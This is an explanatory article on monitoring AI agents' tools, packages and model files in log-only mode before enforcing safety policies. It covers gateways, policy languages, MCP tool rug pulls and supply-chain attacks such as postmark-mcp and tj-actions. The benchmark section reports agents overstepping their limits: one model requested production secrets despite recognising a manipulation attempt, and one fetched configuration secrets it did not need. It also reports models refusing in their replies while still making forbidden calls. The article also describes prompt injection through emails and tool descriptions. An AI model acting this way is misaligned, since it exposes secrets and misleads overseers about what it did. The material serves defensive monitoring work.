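# Monitoring AI system components without blocking before enforcing safety policies

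## What it means to monitor without blocking

An AI system usually has several components. A shop that uses an AI agent (a language model that can act through other software) for customer service also depends on the software packages the agent runs on, the model file, the documents and databases the agent reads, and the outside tools it can operate. Any of these components can be unsafe, so organisations set policies, which are rules or trained classifiers that determine which components and actions to allow. But if the writers of a new policy misjudge how the system normally behaves, the policy will block legitimate work as soon as someone turns it on.

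Observe mode is a setting that reveals such faults before enforcement begins. The system checks real traffic against the policy and records each decision, but does not act on it. In enforce mode, the system also acts on its decisions, blocking any action the policy denies. Vendors use many names for observe mode, including report-only, log-only, detect, audit, inspect-only, count and shadow mode.

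### One refund in both modes

Suppose the shop lets its agent refund up to $500, and a customer whose sofa arrived broken asks for $620. The agent agrees and makes a tool call (a request to an outside program) to pay the refund. The call passes through a gateway, a relay between the agent and its tools, where the policy compares $620 with the $500 limit and returns the decision "deny".

In enforce mode, the gateway stops the call before it reaches the payment program, so no money moves, and the agent gets back an error that it must explain to the customer. In observe mode, the gateway logs "deny" but passes the call on, and the customer receives $620. This event is a would-be block, meaning that it went ahead but enforce mode would have stopped it.

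Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, ran nearly this test on a gateway from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The limit was $1,000, the gateway was in log-only mode, and a script requested refunds of $500 and $2,000. Both requests returned as successful, and the gateway's ordinary log showed them in the same form. The denial of the $2,000 request appeared only in a separate trace (a step-by-step record of how the gateway handled the request), which an operator has to switch on. When Kanno ran the gateway in enforce mode, the ordinary log showed an error with the explanation that policy enforcement had not allowed the call. An operator who checks only the ordinary log during observation therefore sees two successful refunds and may conclude that neither violated the policy.

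Monitoring and enforcement use the same decision about whether to allow a request. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a policy engine that makes this decision and a gateway that then either acts on it or only records it. Web browsers work similarly under Content Security Policy, a standard that lets a website list the places from which its pages may load scripts and other material. In W3C's draft *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2021), every policy has a "disposition" of either "enforce" or "report". The browser tests for violations in the same way under both, but it blocks the request under "enforce" and only reports the violation under "report".

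This separation makes the log useful as evidence. If different code did the observing and the blocking, a month of clean results from the observing code would be little evidence of how the blocking code would behave. The separation also makes promotion, the switch from observing to enforcing, a small technical step. In the AWS product, an operator promotes a policy by changing one field and can reverse the change with the same field. The policy keeps its name and definition.

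### Checking before the action, reviewing after it

The shop could also learn of the $620 refund from a program that reviews the day's payments every night. Like observe mode, that program would find the same breach without blocking anything. But no setting could make it block the refund, because the money has already gone by the time it runs.

A check that can later become a block has to run on the path between the agent and the tool and return its answer before the call goes through. To convert the nightly review into such a check, the shop's engineers would have to move it onto that path, make it fast enough that customers tolerate the wait, and rewrite any rule that depends on later facts, such as whether the customer ever sent the sofa back. They would also have to decide what happens to refunds when the check crashes. The result would be a different check, so the error rates they had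 measured on the nightly review would no longer apply.

A check in the path can still run too late to block an action. The W3C draft distinguishes a pre-request check, which the browser runs before a request reaches the network, from a post-request check, which it runs on the response. A post-request check can keep the page from using the response, but the request has already been sent. For refunds, the equivalent would be a check on the payment program's reply, which would run too late to stop the refund.

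Network security drew this distinction about twenty years ago. Intrusion detection systems used passive sensors that read a copy of the traffic, while intrusion prevention systems sat in line and could stop it. Enterprise Networking Planet's *Network Intrusion Prevention Buyer’s Guide* (undated) cites a Gartner estimate that companies initially ran 25 percent of their prevention systems with blocking switched off, while administrators watched what the devices detected and gained confidence in them. According to TaoSecurity's *Comment on Draft NIST Publications* (2006), vendors had sold prevention systems as a cure for false alarms, but the inspection logic was the same as before, and many disappointed customers ended up in detect-only mode. The post adds that managers generally let a team with passive sensors do almost anything it likes. This is one reason observation is much easier to introduce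 than blocking.

SecurityBrief, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI uses a system to monitor its internal coding agents after they act. Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of agent runs and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. Lower latency could eventually allow checks before the agents act, according to the article.

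Later review has the advantage of covering the whole run. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for recording what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list what a run can leave behind: instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations, and messages between agents. They note that finding the cause of a failure often means locating the responsible step within a long execution. An in-line check on a single refund has much less information to use. Organisations with the resources for both have good reason to run both, as long as they don't treat the nightly review as a policy that will later be enforced.

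### What a policy checks, and how it can be wrong

When a component can best be checked depends on its type. Software packages (ready-made code, usually written by outsiders) and model files arrive before the agent does any work, so the natural time to check them is when someone installs or loads them. This check is especially important for model files because some formats can carry code that runs on loading. Data sources supply text while the agent is working, so the check belongs where the text enters the model's input. The risks there are false information and prompt injection, which is text an outsider has written into the content so that the system follows the outsider's instructions. Tools let the agent change things in the world, so the check belongs at the point where the agent calls them.

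A check at one of these places can easily miss a problem that began at another. If a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to refund $480, the policy on tool calls allows the refund because it is below the limit.

That refund is a missed case, an unsafe event that the policy does not flag. The opposite error is a false alarm, a harmless event that the policy does flag. The $620 refund may well be a false alarm, if the sofa did arrive broken and a manager had agreed to the sum. Both kinds of error occur because the policy checks the amount, while the shop cares whether the refund is proper.

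False alarms can also come from a mistake in writing the rule. *Understanding Cedar policies*, AWS's guide to the language its customers use to write these rules, includes a sample policy meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below $500. If enforced, the policy would refuse a customer owed exactly $500. Because refunds are often round sums, monitoring would probably expose the mistake quickly, without blocking the customer's refund.

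Three more terms help describe how often a policy errs. If the agent makes 10,000 refund calls in a month and 50 of them are unsafe, the base rate, the share of all events that are unsafe, is 0.5 percent. If the policy flags 80 calls and 40 of those are unsafe, its precision, the share of flagged events that are unsafe, is 50 percent. Its recall, the share of unsafe events that it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent.

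The low base rate explains why half the alarms are false. The policy flagged only 40 of the 9,950 harmless calls, or 0.4 percent, but harmless calls are so numerous that even this small error rate produces as many alarms as the unsafe calls do. Recall also takes much more work to estimate than precision. Staff can estimate precision by reading the 80 flagged calls, but to estimate recall they have to look for 10 unsafe calls among the 9,920 that the policy did not flag.

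### Where the practice comes from

Browsers, operating systems and web firewalls had observe-only modes before anyone needed them for AI agents, and each mode addressed a somewhat different problem.

Content Security Policy is meant to limit cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in someone else's web page. A site that adopts it has to list every place its pages load scripts from, and older sites often did not know them all. Scripts written directly into the page were a particular problem because a browser cannot tell the site's own from an attacker's. W3C's *Content Security Policy 1.0* (2012) acknowledged that applying the standard to an existing site often takes considerable work. A mistake in the list could break the site for its visitors.

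Mozilla (2010), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, had already described a solution to this on its specification wiki. A site sends a report-only header, an instruction that accompanies the page, to measure how much a policy would break. The W3C standard adopted this header. The visitor's browser tests the page against the policy, loads everything regardless, and reports violations to an address the site chooses. A site can also send this header alongside the enforcing one, so that browsers keep enforcing its existing policy while they monitor a stricter one.

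SELinux is an addition to Linux that restricts what each program can access. Oracle's *Setting SELinux Modes* explains that enforcing mode denies access unless a rule grants it. A new application is therefore likely to fail if nobody has written rules for it. Permissive mode, described in the help text of Android's published copy of the Linux kernel as "log everything, deny nothing", lets the application run and logs what enforcing mode would have denied. Administrators can then use the log to write the missing rules.

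Administrators sometimes made the whole machine permissive to diagnose one program, which removed the protection from all the others. Red Hat's *Permissive Domains* describes how an administrator can instead make a single process permissive while the system keeps enforcing its rules for the rest. In an example log in Red Hat's *Denials for Permissive Domains*, an action that would otherwise have been blocked appears as a denial message with the entry "success=yes".

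Web firewalls filter requests to a website, often with rules that a vendor has written for all its customers. These rules do not fit every site, and a legitimate address may match a pattern meant for attacks. AWS documents a count mode for its firewall that records matches without changing how requests are handled, so operators can find false matches before they affect visitors. AWS's *Testing and tuning* warns that switching a rule from blocking to count mode opens the site to attacks the rule used to stop.

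The totals in such logs can be too high or too low. According to AWS, count mode generally produces more matches than production will, because a rule that only counts does not end the evaluation, and later rules may match the same request again. SELinux can undercount. Red Hat's *Changing SELinux to permissive mode* notes that the system logs each denial message only once in that mode, so a thousand repetitions of one would-be block may look like a single event. Anyone calculating an error rate from an observe-mode log should first check what each line represents.

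### The order of work

The work begins with listing the system's components, including those that other components bring in. The next step is to place observation points so that as much of the system's real activity as possible passes through an inline policy. The share that does is the policy's coverage. If the shop's agent can also pay refunds through an older interface that bypasses the gateway, those refunds won't appear in the log, however long the observation lasts.

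A named person should then be responsible for reading the log, and should know where the decisions appear and have the authority to act on them. This step is easy to skip. A similar omission can occur in browser monitoring. According to MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header*, a reference page for web developers, the header has no effect unless the site specifies where reports should go.

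Before the first result comes in, the team sets the observation window (the period for which the policy will run in observe mode) and the criteria for promoting the policy to enforcement. AWS suggests days or weeks of production traffic for its agent gateway. The right length depends on the business. A furniture shop would learn little from two quiet weeks in October about the returns that follow its January sale. The shop might require, for instance, that the policy flag no more than one harmless refund in a thousand over six weeks. Setting both in advance matters because people who have seen the results can always find a reason to extend the window or relax the criteria.

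When the observation window closes, the team decides whether to enforce the policy, change it and observe again, or withdraw it. AWS advises preparing and tuning its web firewall in a test environment before doing so in production. For the switch to blocking, it recommends an alarm for unexpected rises in blocked requests, a procedure for returning quickly to count mode, and at least two more weeks of monitoring.

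During monitoring, the $620 refunds still go out, and some may be fraudulent. The shop can limit the loss by using the same approach as the browsers, enforcing a $1,000 cap from the first day while it monitors the $500 limit without enforcing it.

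## Observing the tools an agent calls

The shop needs a gateway that can enforce the $1,000 refund cap and, for the same tool call, only record whether the refund would exceed the $500 limit. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS service Kanno used for the refund test, can do this. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that the policies are kept outside the agent's code. A security team can therefore change a limit without rewriting the agent.

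The gateway covers all of an agent's tool calls only if the agent can't reach the tools another way. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, since June 2026 operators can make a program hosted on AgentCore accept requests only from the gateway. For tools hosted elsewhere, the shop has to close the direct route itself, for example by giving the payment program's password to the gateway but not to the agent.

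### How the gateway decides

Each policy in Cedar, AgentCore's policy language, permits or forbids a tool call and specifies who is making it, which tool and gateway it uses, and the conditions that must hold.

AWS's *Policy Overview* gives the example of a $450 refund. The gateway receives a signed token that identifies the caller as "refund-agent" and a tool call that contains the order number and the amount. It combines these into one request, and the policy engine checks whether this caller may use the refund tool on this gateway with these arguments. The sample policy permits refund-agent to issue refunds below $500, so the engine returns "allow".

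The engine denies any request that no policy permits, a principle known as default deny. Under the sample policy, it would deny a $620 refund even though no rule forbids it. A single matching forbid also overrides any number of permits.

Adding a permit can therefore only turn denials into approvals, and adding a forbid can only turn approvals into denials. Suppose an active permit covers refunds up to $1,000, and a team wants to observe the effect of a $500 limit. If the team writes the limit as another permit, for refunds up to $500, it will never change a decision, because the existing permit already allows those refunds. The log would show no changed decisions, and the $620 refunds would still be approved after the team promoted the policy. The team has to write the limit as a forbid on amounts above $500.

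### Observing one policy or the whole engine

AgentCore has an observe mode for individual policies and another for the whole engine, both called LOG_ONLY. An operator sets each policy to ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY, and sets the engine to ENFORCE or LOG_ONLY when connecting it to a gateway.

| | Active policy | Policy in observe mode |
|---|---|---|
| **Engine enforcing** | The gateway carries out the decision | The engine records the result, and active policies still block |
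| **Engine in observe mode** | The engine records the decision, and the gateway blocks nothing | The engine records the result, and the gateway blocks nothing |

An active policy in an observing engine is dangerous because, as AWS notes, the gateway does not act on the engine's decision. Suppose the shop already enforces its $1,000 cap and wants to try out a rule against refunds by bank transfer. If someone sets the whole engine to LOG_ONLY instead of just the new policy, the cap stops working too, and a $5,000 refund goes out. Customers are unlikely to report the mistake, since the only effect they see is more refunds.

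An operator can misread the list of policies. In AWS's example, each policy has an enforcement mode and a separate status, and a policy in observe mode has the status "ACTIVE". The engine's own mode is part of the gateway's configuration, so every policy in the list can be active while the system blocks nothing. After any change of mode, an operator can check whether the system blocks requests by sending one that an active policy ought to deny, such as a $5,000 refund on a dummy order.

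A new policy enforces by default, so if an operator creates one without specifying a mode, it starts blocking real requests within seconds.

Running the whole engine in observe mode makes sense before a gateway has enforced any policies. A newly connected engine denies by default, so it would block every call that has no permit. In observe mode, the engine logs those denials but lets the calls proceed, and the team can write the missing permits, much as SELinux administrators do in permissive mode. Once the gateway is enforcing, the team should observe later policies one at a time.

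### Matches, flips and incomplete evaluations

For each observed policy, AgentCore counts the requests it matched (LogOnlyMatches) and the requests on which it would have changed the decision (LogOnlyDecisionFlips). The two counts can differ. Suppose the shop enforces a $1,000 cap on refunds and observes a policy that forbids refunds above $500. In one month the agent requests 300 refunds above $500, of which 40 are also above $1,000. The observed policy has 300 matches but only 260 flips, or would-be blocks, because the engine already denied the other 40.

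When the new policy is a permit, a flip instead means that the engine denied a request the policy would have allowed. A high count may mean that the policy allows more than its writer intended.

Adding up the flips of several policies can overstate the disruption. If the shop also observes a policy that forbids bank transfers, a $620 refund by transfer counts as a flip for both policies, but enforcing both would stop only one refund.

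Another metric, LogOnlyEvalIncomplete, counts requests for which the engine only partly evaluated the observed policies. The enforced decision is unaffected, but the log may lack entries for those requests, and an unlogged flip looks the same as no flip. The shop's limit of one harmless refund in a thousand allows 10 errors in a month of 10,000 calls. If 200 evaluations were incomplete, there would be 20 times as many uncertain results as permitted errors. AWS recommends an alarm on a sustained rate of incomplete evaluations. The team should also check whether they cluster on one tool, because the policy may then be almost untested on that tool.

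For policies that use a classifier, AgentCore also records confidence scores, which help in choosing a threshold.

### How a policy with zero flips can block refunds

AWS calls the flip count the key signal for promotion and says a sustained zero means that promotion will not block current traffic. That is true only while the active policies stay the same, because the engine tests each observed policy with the active ones but never with other observed policies.

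Suppose the shop's active permit covers refunds up to $500, and staff pay larger ones by hand. The shop wants the agent to handle more of these refunds, so it puts a permit for refunds up to $1,000 into observe mode. It also puts a forbid on refunds by bank transfer into observe mode, because fraudsters have used transfers to divert money. Customers pay by transfer only for expensive furniture. One such customer's sofa arrived broken, and the agent requests a $620 refund by transfer.

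| Policies applied | Decision on the $620 transfer | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Active permit up to $500 | Deny | The enforced decision |
| Active permit and observed forbid on transfers | Deny | A match for the forbid, but no flip |
| Active permit and observed permit up to $1,000 | Allow | A match and a flip for the new permit |
| All three | Deny | Nothing, because the engine does not test this combination |

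After six weeks the forbid has no flips, because every refund by transfer was above $500 and the engine had already denied it. The team promotes the forbid and, as expected, no decisions change. Later the team promotes the new permit, whose flips suggested that the agent would now refund the sofa customer. Her refund still fails because the forbid blocks it, along with every other refund by transfer between $500 and $1,000.

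Comparing matches with flips gives some warning. A forbid with many matches and no flips applies to real requests, but something else is currently stopping them. If the forbid has no matches either, the traffic has not tested it.

It is safest to promote one policy at a time and restart the observation window for the others. If the shop promotes the permit first, the forbid begins to show flips, and staff can read the affected requests before deciding whether to promote it. Until the forbid is promoted too, however, larger transfers go out and nothing blocks the fraudulent ones. The shop could avoid this risk by keeping the arguments of past requests and running them through all the planned policies in a test environment.

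### Whether agents behave differently under observation

An observe-mode log can forecast the effects of enforcement only if the agent will attempt roughly the same calls once enforcement begins. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested this with a benchmark in *Mind the GAP*. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mock tools from six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and planted invented personal data in the tools' responses.

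Each field had seven scenarios in which the user asked for something the rules prohibited, usually with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions), and two with only legitimate requests. Cartagena and Teixeira also varied the wording of the requests and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). They ran every combination three times in each of three modes, which gave them 17,420 usable runs.

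Besides observe and enforce mode, there was an unmonitored mode with no policies. In enforce mode, the policies blocked forbidden calls and masked personal data in the tools' responses. A run counted as safe if the model attempted no forbidden call, whether or not a policy would have stopped it, so the scores are comparable across modes.

Observation changed the share of safe runs by at most 2.7 percentage points for any model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is limited evidence that observation has no effect, because with about 252 runs in each group the study could reliably detect only differences of 10 to 13 points or more. A stronger reason to expect no effect is that the model received the same instructions, tool descriptions and tool responses with or without observation, so it could not tell whether it was being observed. The same reasoning would not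 apply to a gateway that noticeably slowed calls or altered responses while observing.

Enforcement did not detectably reduce forbidden attempts either. The largest difference from unmonitored mode was 4.5 points, and the same limit on detection applies, so a small deterrent effect is still possible. The number of forbidden attempts in an observe-mode log is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many will occur once the policy starts blocking, at least up to the first denial in a run, after which some agents stop and others retry through a different tool.

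Enforcement did reduce leaks, which the study defines as runs where the model made a forbidden call and personal data appeared in its reply. Under the neutral system prompt, the reduction ranged from 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31 points for GLM-4.7. Enforce mode both blocked calls and masked data, so these figures measure the combined effect, and a gateway that only blocks calls might reduce leaks less.

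In one run, Claude recognized in its reasoning that a request was a manipulation attempt, but still requested four production passwords and keys on the grounds that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The policies blocked the calls because the run was in enforce mode. In observe mode, they would have logged the calls and let them return the secrets.

### What the results mean for reading a log

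The benchmark also gives teams a reason to monitor tool calls even if they already review the agent's text, because an agent can refuse a request in its reply and still make a forbidden call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused the request in its text in 266 runs, but in 211 of those it had also made a forbidden call.

The system prompt had a large effect on the results. GPT-5.2 attempted no forbidden call in 31 percent of runs with the neutral prompt, in 73 percent when Cartagena and Teixeira added a paragraph about checking authorisation, and in 16 percent when they added encouragement to use tools. The shop therefore needs a new observation window whenever it rewrites its agent's instructions. Even if the policy and tools stay the same, the old counts may no longer predict what the agent will do.

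Legitimate requests triggered the rules in 147 of 3,887 runs, or 3.8 percent. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 92 of these and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for none, so a false-alarm rate measured with one model may not hold for another. In one case, the user asked DeepSeek to check a single logging setting. The model looked it up, then made another call that requested the entire configuration, including secrets. Cartagena and Teixeira count this as a false positive because the user had asked for nothing improper, but a security team might well call it a correct alarm because the agent requested secrets it didn't need. Reviewers have to agree on whether they are judging the user's request or the agent's call before they can calculate precision.

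*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent for checks that ran before each tool call, although those checks also recovered only 19.9 percent of the agents' failures. The false-positive rate is far below the 3.8 percent, but the comparison is loose because these checks targeted faulty calls, such as those missing a customer number, while the GAP policies targeted forbidden ones. Most of the paper's team works for Vectara, whose agent platform is one of the three in the benchmark.

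A gateway log records only the calls an agent makes, so it can miss failures where the agent leaves out a required call. Naik and colleagues found that these omissions made up 52 to 57 percent of failures among the stronger models. If the shop's agent pays a refund without first looking up the order, the gateway records an ordinary refund request. Their software could check for omissions because it also received the agent's current plan.

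Judging each call separately has a similar weakness. Cartagena and Teixeira describe an agent that queries a patient list and then a medication database. A policy might allow each query, yet the agent can combine the answers into information that the user has no right to see. They cite work in which attacks built from individually harmless calls succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. A policy that evaluates one request at a time will log every step of such an attack as allowed.

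The benchmark's violation rates are a poor estimate of what an organization would see in practice. The mock tools had no logins and returned all their data regardless of what the model requested. In four of the six fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden because the tool's description labeled the data as sensitive. A real policy would usually allow some of those calls. The prompts were only in English, and each run contained a single user request.

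The models in the study are also dated. Cartagena and Teixeira collected their data in February 2026, and by November AWS had made Claude Opus 5 the default for its managed agents in its commercial regions. An organisation can repeat the experiment on the model it uses, since the code is public and the original cost only about $120 in fees to model providers.

### When a tool changes after approval

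A gateway policy identifies a tool by its name and checks the arguments of each call. It does not verify that the program behind the name still behaves as it did when the organisation approved it.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. It sends the agent a definition of each tool, with its name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it accepts. The model reads these descriptions to decide which tool to use.

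In September 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as users expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September and describes the package as a copy of an official library from Postmark, an email company. According to The Stack, Postmark said it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package". The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

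A gateway log would not have helped those users much. The agent requested the same kind of message to the same recipients before and after the update, and the tool added the extra address after the call had passed the gateway. Any policy that allowed the agent to email customers would have kept allowing these calls, so the log would have shown no would-be blocks. The evidence was in the email service's records, which Postmark advised affected users to check.

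Security researchers call such an attack a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes several forms. An attacker may replace a tool's description with one that contains hidden instructions, reroute its traffic to another server, or alter its code while its definition stays the same. The attacker may also make the change in small steps that each look too minor to investigate. According to the catalogue, MCP clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

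### Recording a tool and logging the differences

The remedy is to save a record of each tool at approval and regularly compare the tool with that record. The record should hold the full text of the description, because a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) shows only that something has changed. It should also include the approver's name and the approval date.

This check can run in observe mode like any other policy. Under enforcement, the agent loses any tool that doesn't match its approved record until someone approves the new version. A team can treat different kinds of mismatch differently, and a sensible starting point might look like this.

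| Recorded at approval | Example of a later difference | Initial handling |
|---|---|---|
| Description | New text tells the model to read another file first | Log it, and have a person read the new text |
| Arguments | The refund amount changes from dollars to cents | Log it, and retest every policy that uses the amount |
| Permissions | An email tool that could only send now also asks to read the inbox | Suspend the tool until someone approves the change |
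| Destination | Requests go to a different host | Suspend the tool until someone approves the change |

The change from dollars to cents shows why these differences belong next to the log of policy decisions. With a limit of 500, every refund above $5 would appear as a violation, and a reviewer who did not know about the new unit could waste days looking for a fault in the agent.

Tools change often, which supports starting mostly in observe mode. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that, by the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5 percent of the tools in its initial set and withdrawn another 22.1 percent. An organization that suspended every tool the first time it changed could lose a large part of its agent's abilities to routine updates.

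Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the official public MCP registry, where anyone can publish a server. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1 percent had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. In 40.6 percent the change was silent, meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Among servers that changed, at least half first changed on the day of publication. A yearly review of approved tools would be too slow for these servers.

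Most of these changes are probably innocent. Kraishan recorded 4,909 changes to descriptions, and a scan of the source code of 14,353 servers found no overt case of hidden instructions in tool descriptions, although the scanner could not have recognised disguised ones. Moves to a different host were much rarer, with 441 cases at 370 servers. Kraishan considers most of them routine migrations, but notes that neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. He recommends asking the user to consent again when a tool moves to a new host. Such moves are rare enough to make this practical, and the possible harm is serious because the new host receives everything the agent sends to the tool. For a tool as important as refunds, someone has to be available to approve a legitimate move quickly.

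Servers with silent changes also had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity security finding. Kraishan attributes both to careless development, and the data do not show that one causes the other. A team with many tools can still use the association to decide which ones to review first.

The registry keeps old versions of a server's description, packages and addresses, but Kraishan found that it does not store tool definitions. The organisation has to fetch those from the server and save them for the comparison.

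Where to compare tool definitions depends on how the gateway obtains them. AWS's *MCP servers targets* describes several arrangements for AgentCore. By default, the gateway stores a catalogue of definitions and refreshes it when an operator requests synchronisation, or creates or updates the connection to a server. An operator who changes an unrelated setting may therefore bring in new definitions by accident. The team can save the catalogue before and after each refresh and log the differences. In dynamic mode, the gateway fetches the tools from the server whenever a client requests them, so a new description can reach the agent immediately. A scheduled job then has to fetch the definitions separately and will detect a change only after some delay. For some connections, the operator can instead supply fixed definitions, which the gateway uses until someone replaces them. This protects the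 agent from a rewritten description, but the server's code can still change.

### Changes behind an unchanged definition

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often tools change without any visible sign. They installed 16 published MCP servers, fixed the version of each, and sent the same test requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Of 59 tools, 7 stopped giving their recorded responses even though the version numbers had not changed. Fixing a server's version does not freeze the online services it may query, and may not freeze the other packages it loads. Comparing tool definitions would not reveal a change that affects only a tool's behaviour.

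One method records a tool's responses to a set of test requests when the tool is approved, then later repeats a secret random selection of those requests. The software removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and measures how much the new responses differ from the recorded ones. In a trial with an agent whose tools had changed but had copied descriptions, the check cut the number of tasks with corrupted tool results from 15 of 16 to 9. The agent's task success rate did not change, so a team monitoring only task success would have missed the corruption.

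Test requests can detect a change only if they reach the part of the tool that changed. In the agent trial, two altered tools always passed because they gave the original response to every test request. The original record must also come from a trustworthy version of the tool, and tools whose answers vary widely are hard to judge. Some tools are awkward to test. The shop, for example, cannot check its refund tool every night by paying refunds, so it would need a test account with the payment company.

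Chen and colleagues note that their method cannot detect a tool that sends data elsewhere while its responses stay the same. Postmark-mcp probably fits that description, since it likely returned its usual confirmation after copying an email. Someone who compared the code of versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 before installing the update could have found the added line.

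## Observing software packages and model files

Comparing each new version with the approved one works for all the software packages the shop's agent runs on. This check would have exposed the extra line in postmark-mcp. Timing is harder than for tool calls because some packages run their own code during installation and some model files run code when loaded, so the log may record an attack that is already over.

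### What a team can record

The basic record is an inventory listing the version and hash of every package and model file, including the packages' own dependencies. The shop may be running LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs a common interface to many companies' language models, without having chosen it, because its agent software depends on it. Willison, a software developer who tracks such attacks on his blog, cites a count of 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM.

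In some systems, a version number can be moved to different code. PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, therefore recommends lock files in its *Incident Report* (2026). These files fix the exact version and hash the installer may use. The report warns that "pip freeze", a common command for listing installed packages, records versions but no hashes.

Comparing today's inventory with the last approved one gives a short list of new packages, new versions and, most suspicious, new hashes for unchanged version numbers.

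A team can also log the network addresses that a build contacts. A build is the automated job that downloads the packages, tests them and assembles the finished software. Most builds contact the same few addresses every time, so a new address stands out.

Finally, a deployment check compares the finished software with the approved list just before launch. In observe mode, it only logs a warning about unapproved packages. Even in enforce mode, the check would happen after the build, too late to stop any code that runs during installation.

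### The steps for one new version

Suppose the shop uses version 4.1 of a package and version 4.2 comes out. A team that wants to observe without blocking could proceed as follows:

1. Download version 4.2 without installing it, and record its hash and upload time.
2. Compare its files with version 4.1 and with the source code that the project publishes for 4.2.
3. Install it on a disposable machine that holds no passwords or keys, run the tests, and log every address the machine contacts.
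4. List the differences from the approved inventory, including any packages that 4.2 brings in.
5. Let the normal build and deployment go ahead, with the deployment check logging that nobody has approved 4.2 yet.
6. Have a named person read the results and either add 4.2 and its hash to the approved list or return to 4.1.

The third step protects the shop only if it comes before the normal build, because build machines often hold the keys to the company's cloud account and code. If the reviewer rejects 4.2 after the fifth step, the team has to return to 4.1 and also replace every password and key that 4.2 could have read.

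### How a network log exposed tj-actions

GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, lets projects assemble their builds from reusable components called actions. One of these, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a proposed change would alter, and more than 23,000 repositories used it. In March 2025 attackers modified it to steal secrets. *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, confirms the compromise and lists access keys, GitHub and npm tokens, and private RSA keys among the secrets at risk.

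According to *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025), the attackers attached one malicious commit (a saved change to the code) to all 361 of the action's version tags. Even a build set to use a years-old version therefore ran the new code, without anyone installing an update. The code downloaded a script from gist.githubusercontent.com, a GitHub address for sharing snippets. The script searched the build machine's memory for secrets and printed them in the build log, which anyone can read if the project is public.

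StepSecurity sells Harden-Runner, a monitor for builds. Sharma (2025) explains in *Harden-Runner detection* that the company noticed the attack when the monitor flagged an unexpected address in a build's network traffic. OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), an advisory that GitHub reviewed, also credits StepSecurity's anomaly detection, as does *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025) by Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks, a security company with its own products.

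| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 18:42 to 20:31 | Attackers redirect a tag of another action, reviewdog/action-setup, and through it obtain a token for tj-actions |
| 14 March, 15:10 | Coinbase's agentkit, a framework for AI agents, runs a malicious version aimed at it and leaks a token with write access |
| 14 March, 16:57 | The attackers redirect all the tj-actions tags |
| 14 March, 17:00 or 23:00 | StepSecurity confirms that most versions are malicious |
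| 15 March, 06:30 | The public advisory appears |
| 15 March, 14:00 | GitHub removes the action |
| 15 March, 22:00 | GitHub restores a clean copy |

The accounts differ on when StepSecurity confirmed the attack. Sharma's timeline puts it at 17:00, which would have left about two minutes to investigate after the tags moved. BeyondMachines (2025) gives 23:00, which is more plausible and closer to 23:55, when Semgrep reached the same conclusion in *Popular GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files is compromised* (2025).

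Coinbase's token leaked almost two hours before the wider attack began, although Unit 42 reports that the attackers failed to use it. SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed* cites a count by the security firm Endor Labs that found 218 repositories had leaked secrets, mostly short-lived tokens. Some also leaked credentials for Docker, npm and AWS, according to SC Media's *GitHub Action supply chain attack less impactful than thought*. GitGuardian separately found 1,104 workflows that ran during the attack, of which 276 showed signs of exploitation. The alert came too late to protect the secrets that had leaked, but the affected projects could use it to identify which ones to replace. It also led to the action's removal about 21 hours after the tags moved, which protected projects that had not yet run it.

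The network log revealed the attack because the attackers downloaded their script from outside. Sharma found no evidence that they sent the stolen secrets to another address, so there might have been no unusual traffic if they had put the whole script inside the action. An inventory that recorded the commit behind each tag would have shown the change in either case. Requesting a specific commit in the build is safer still, because nobody can redirect it. GitGuardian found that only 30 percent of the references it examined requested a specific commit.

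### When network alerts are wrong or absent

Harden-Runner compares each build with a baseline of the addresses it normally contacts and sends an alert when the build departs from that baseline. According to StepSecurity's documentation, these alerts work in audit mode, its name for observe mode, but only once the baseline is stable, so a new build runs for a while without them.

The monitor also raised alerts at several customers when ordinary build tools began downloading files from release-assets.githubusercontent.com. According to StepSecurity, the tools were legitimate but the address was new. A team tired of such alerts might allow every address ending in githubusercontent.com, but that would also have allowed the address from which the tj-actions attackers served their script.

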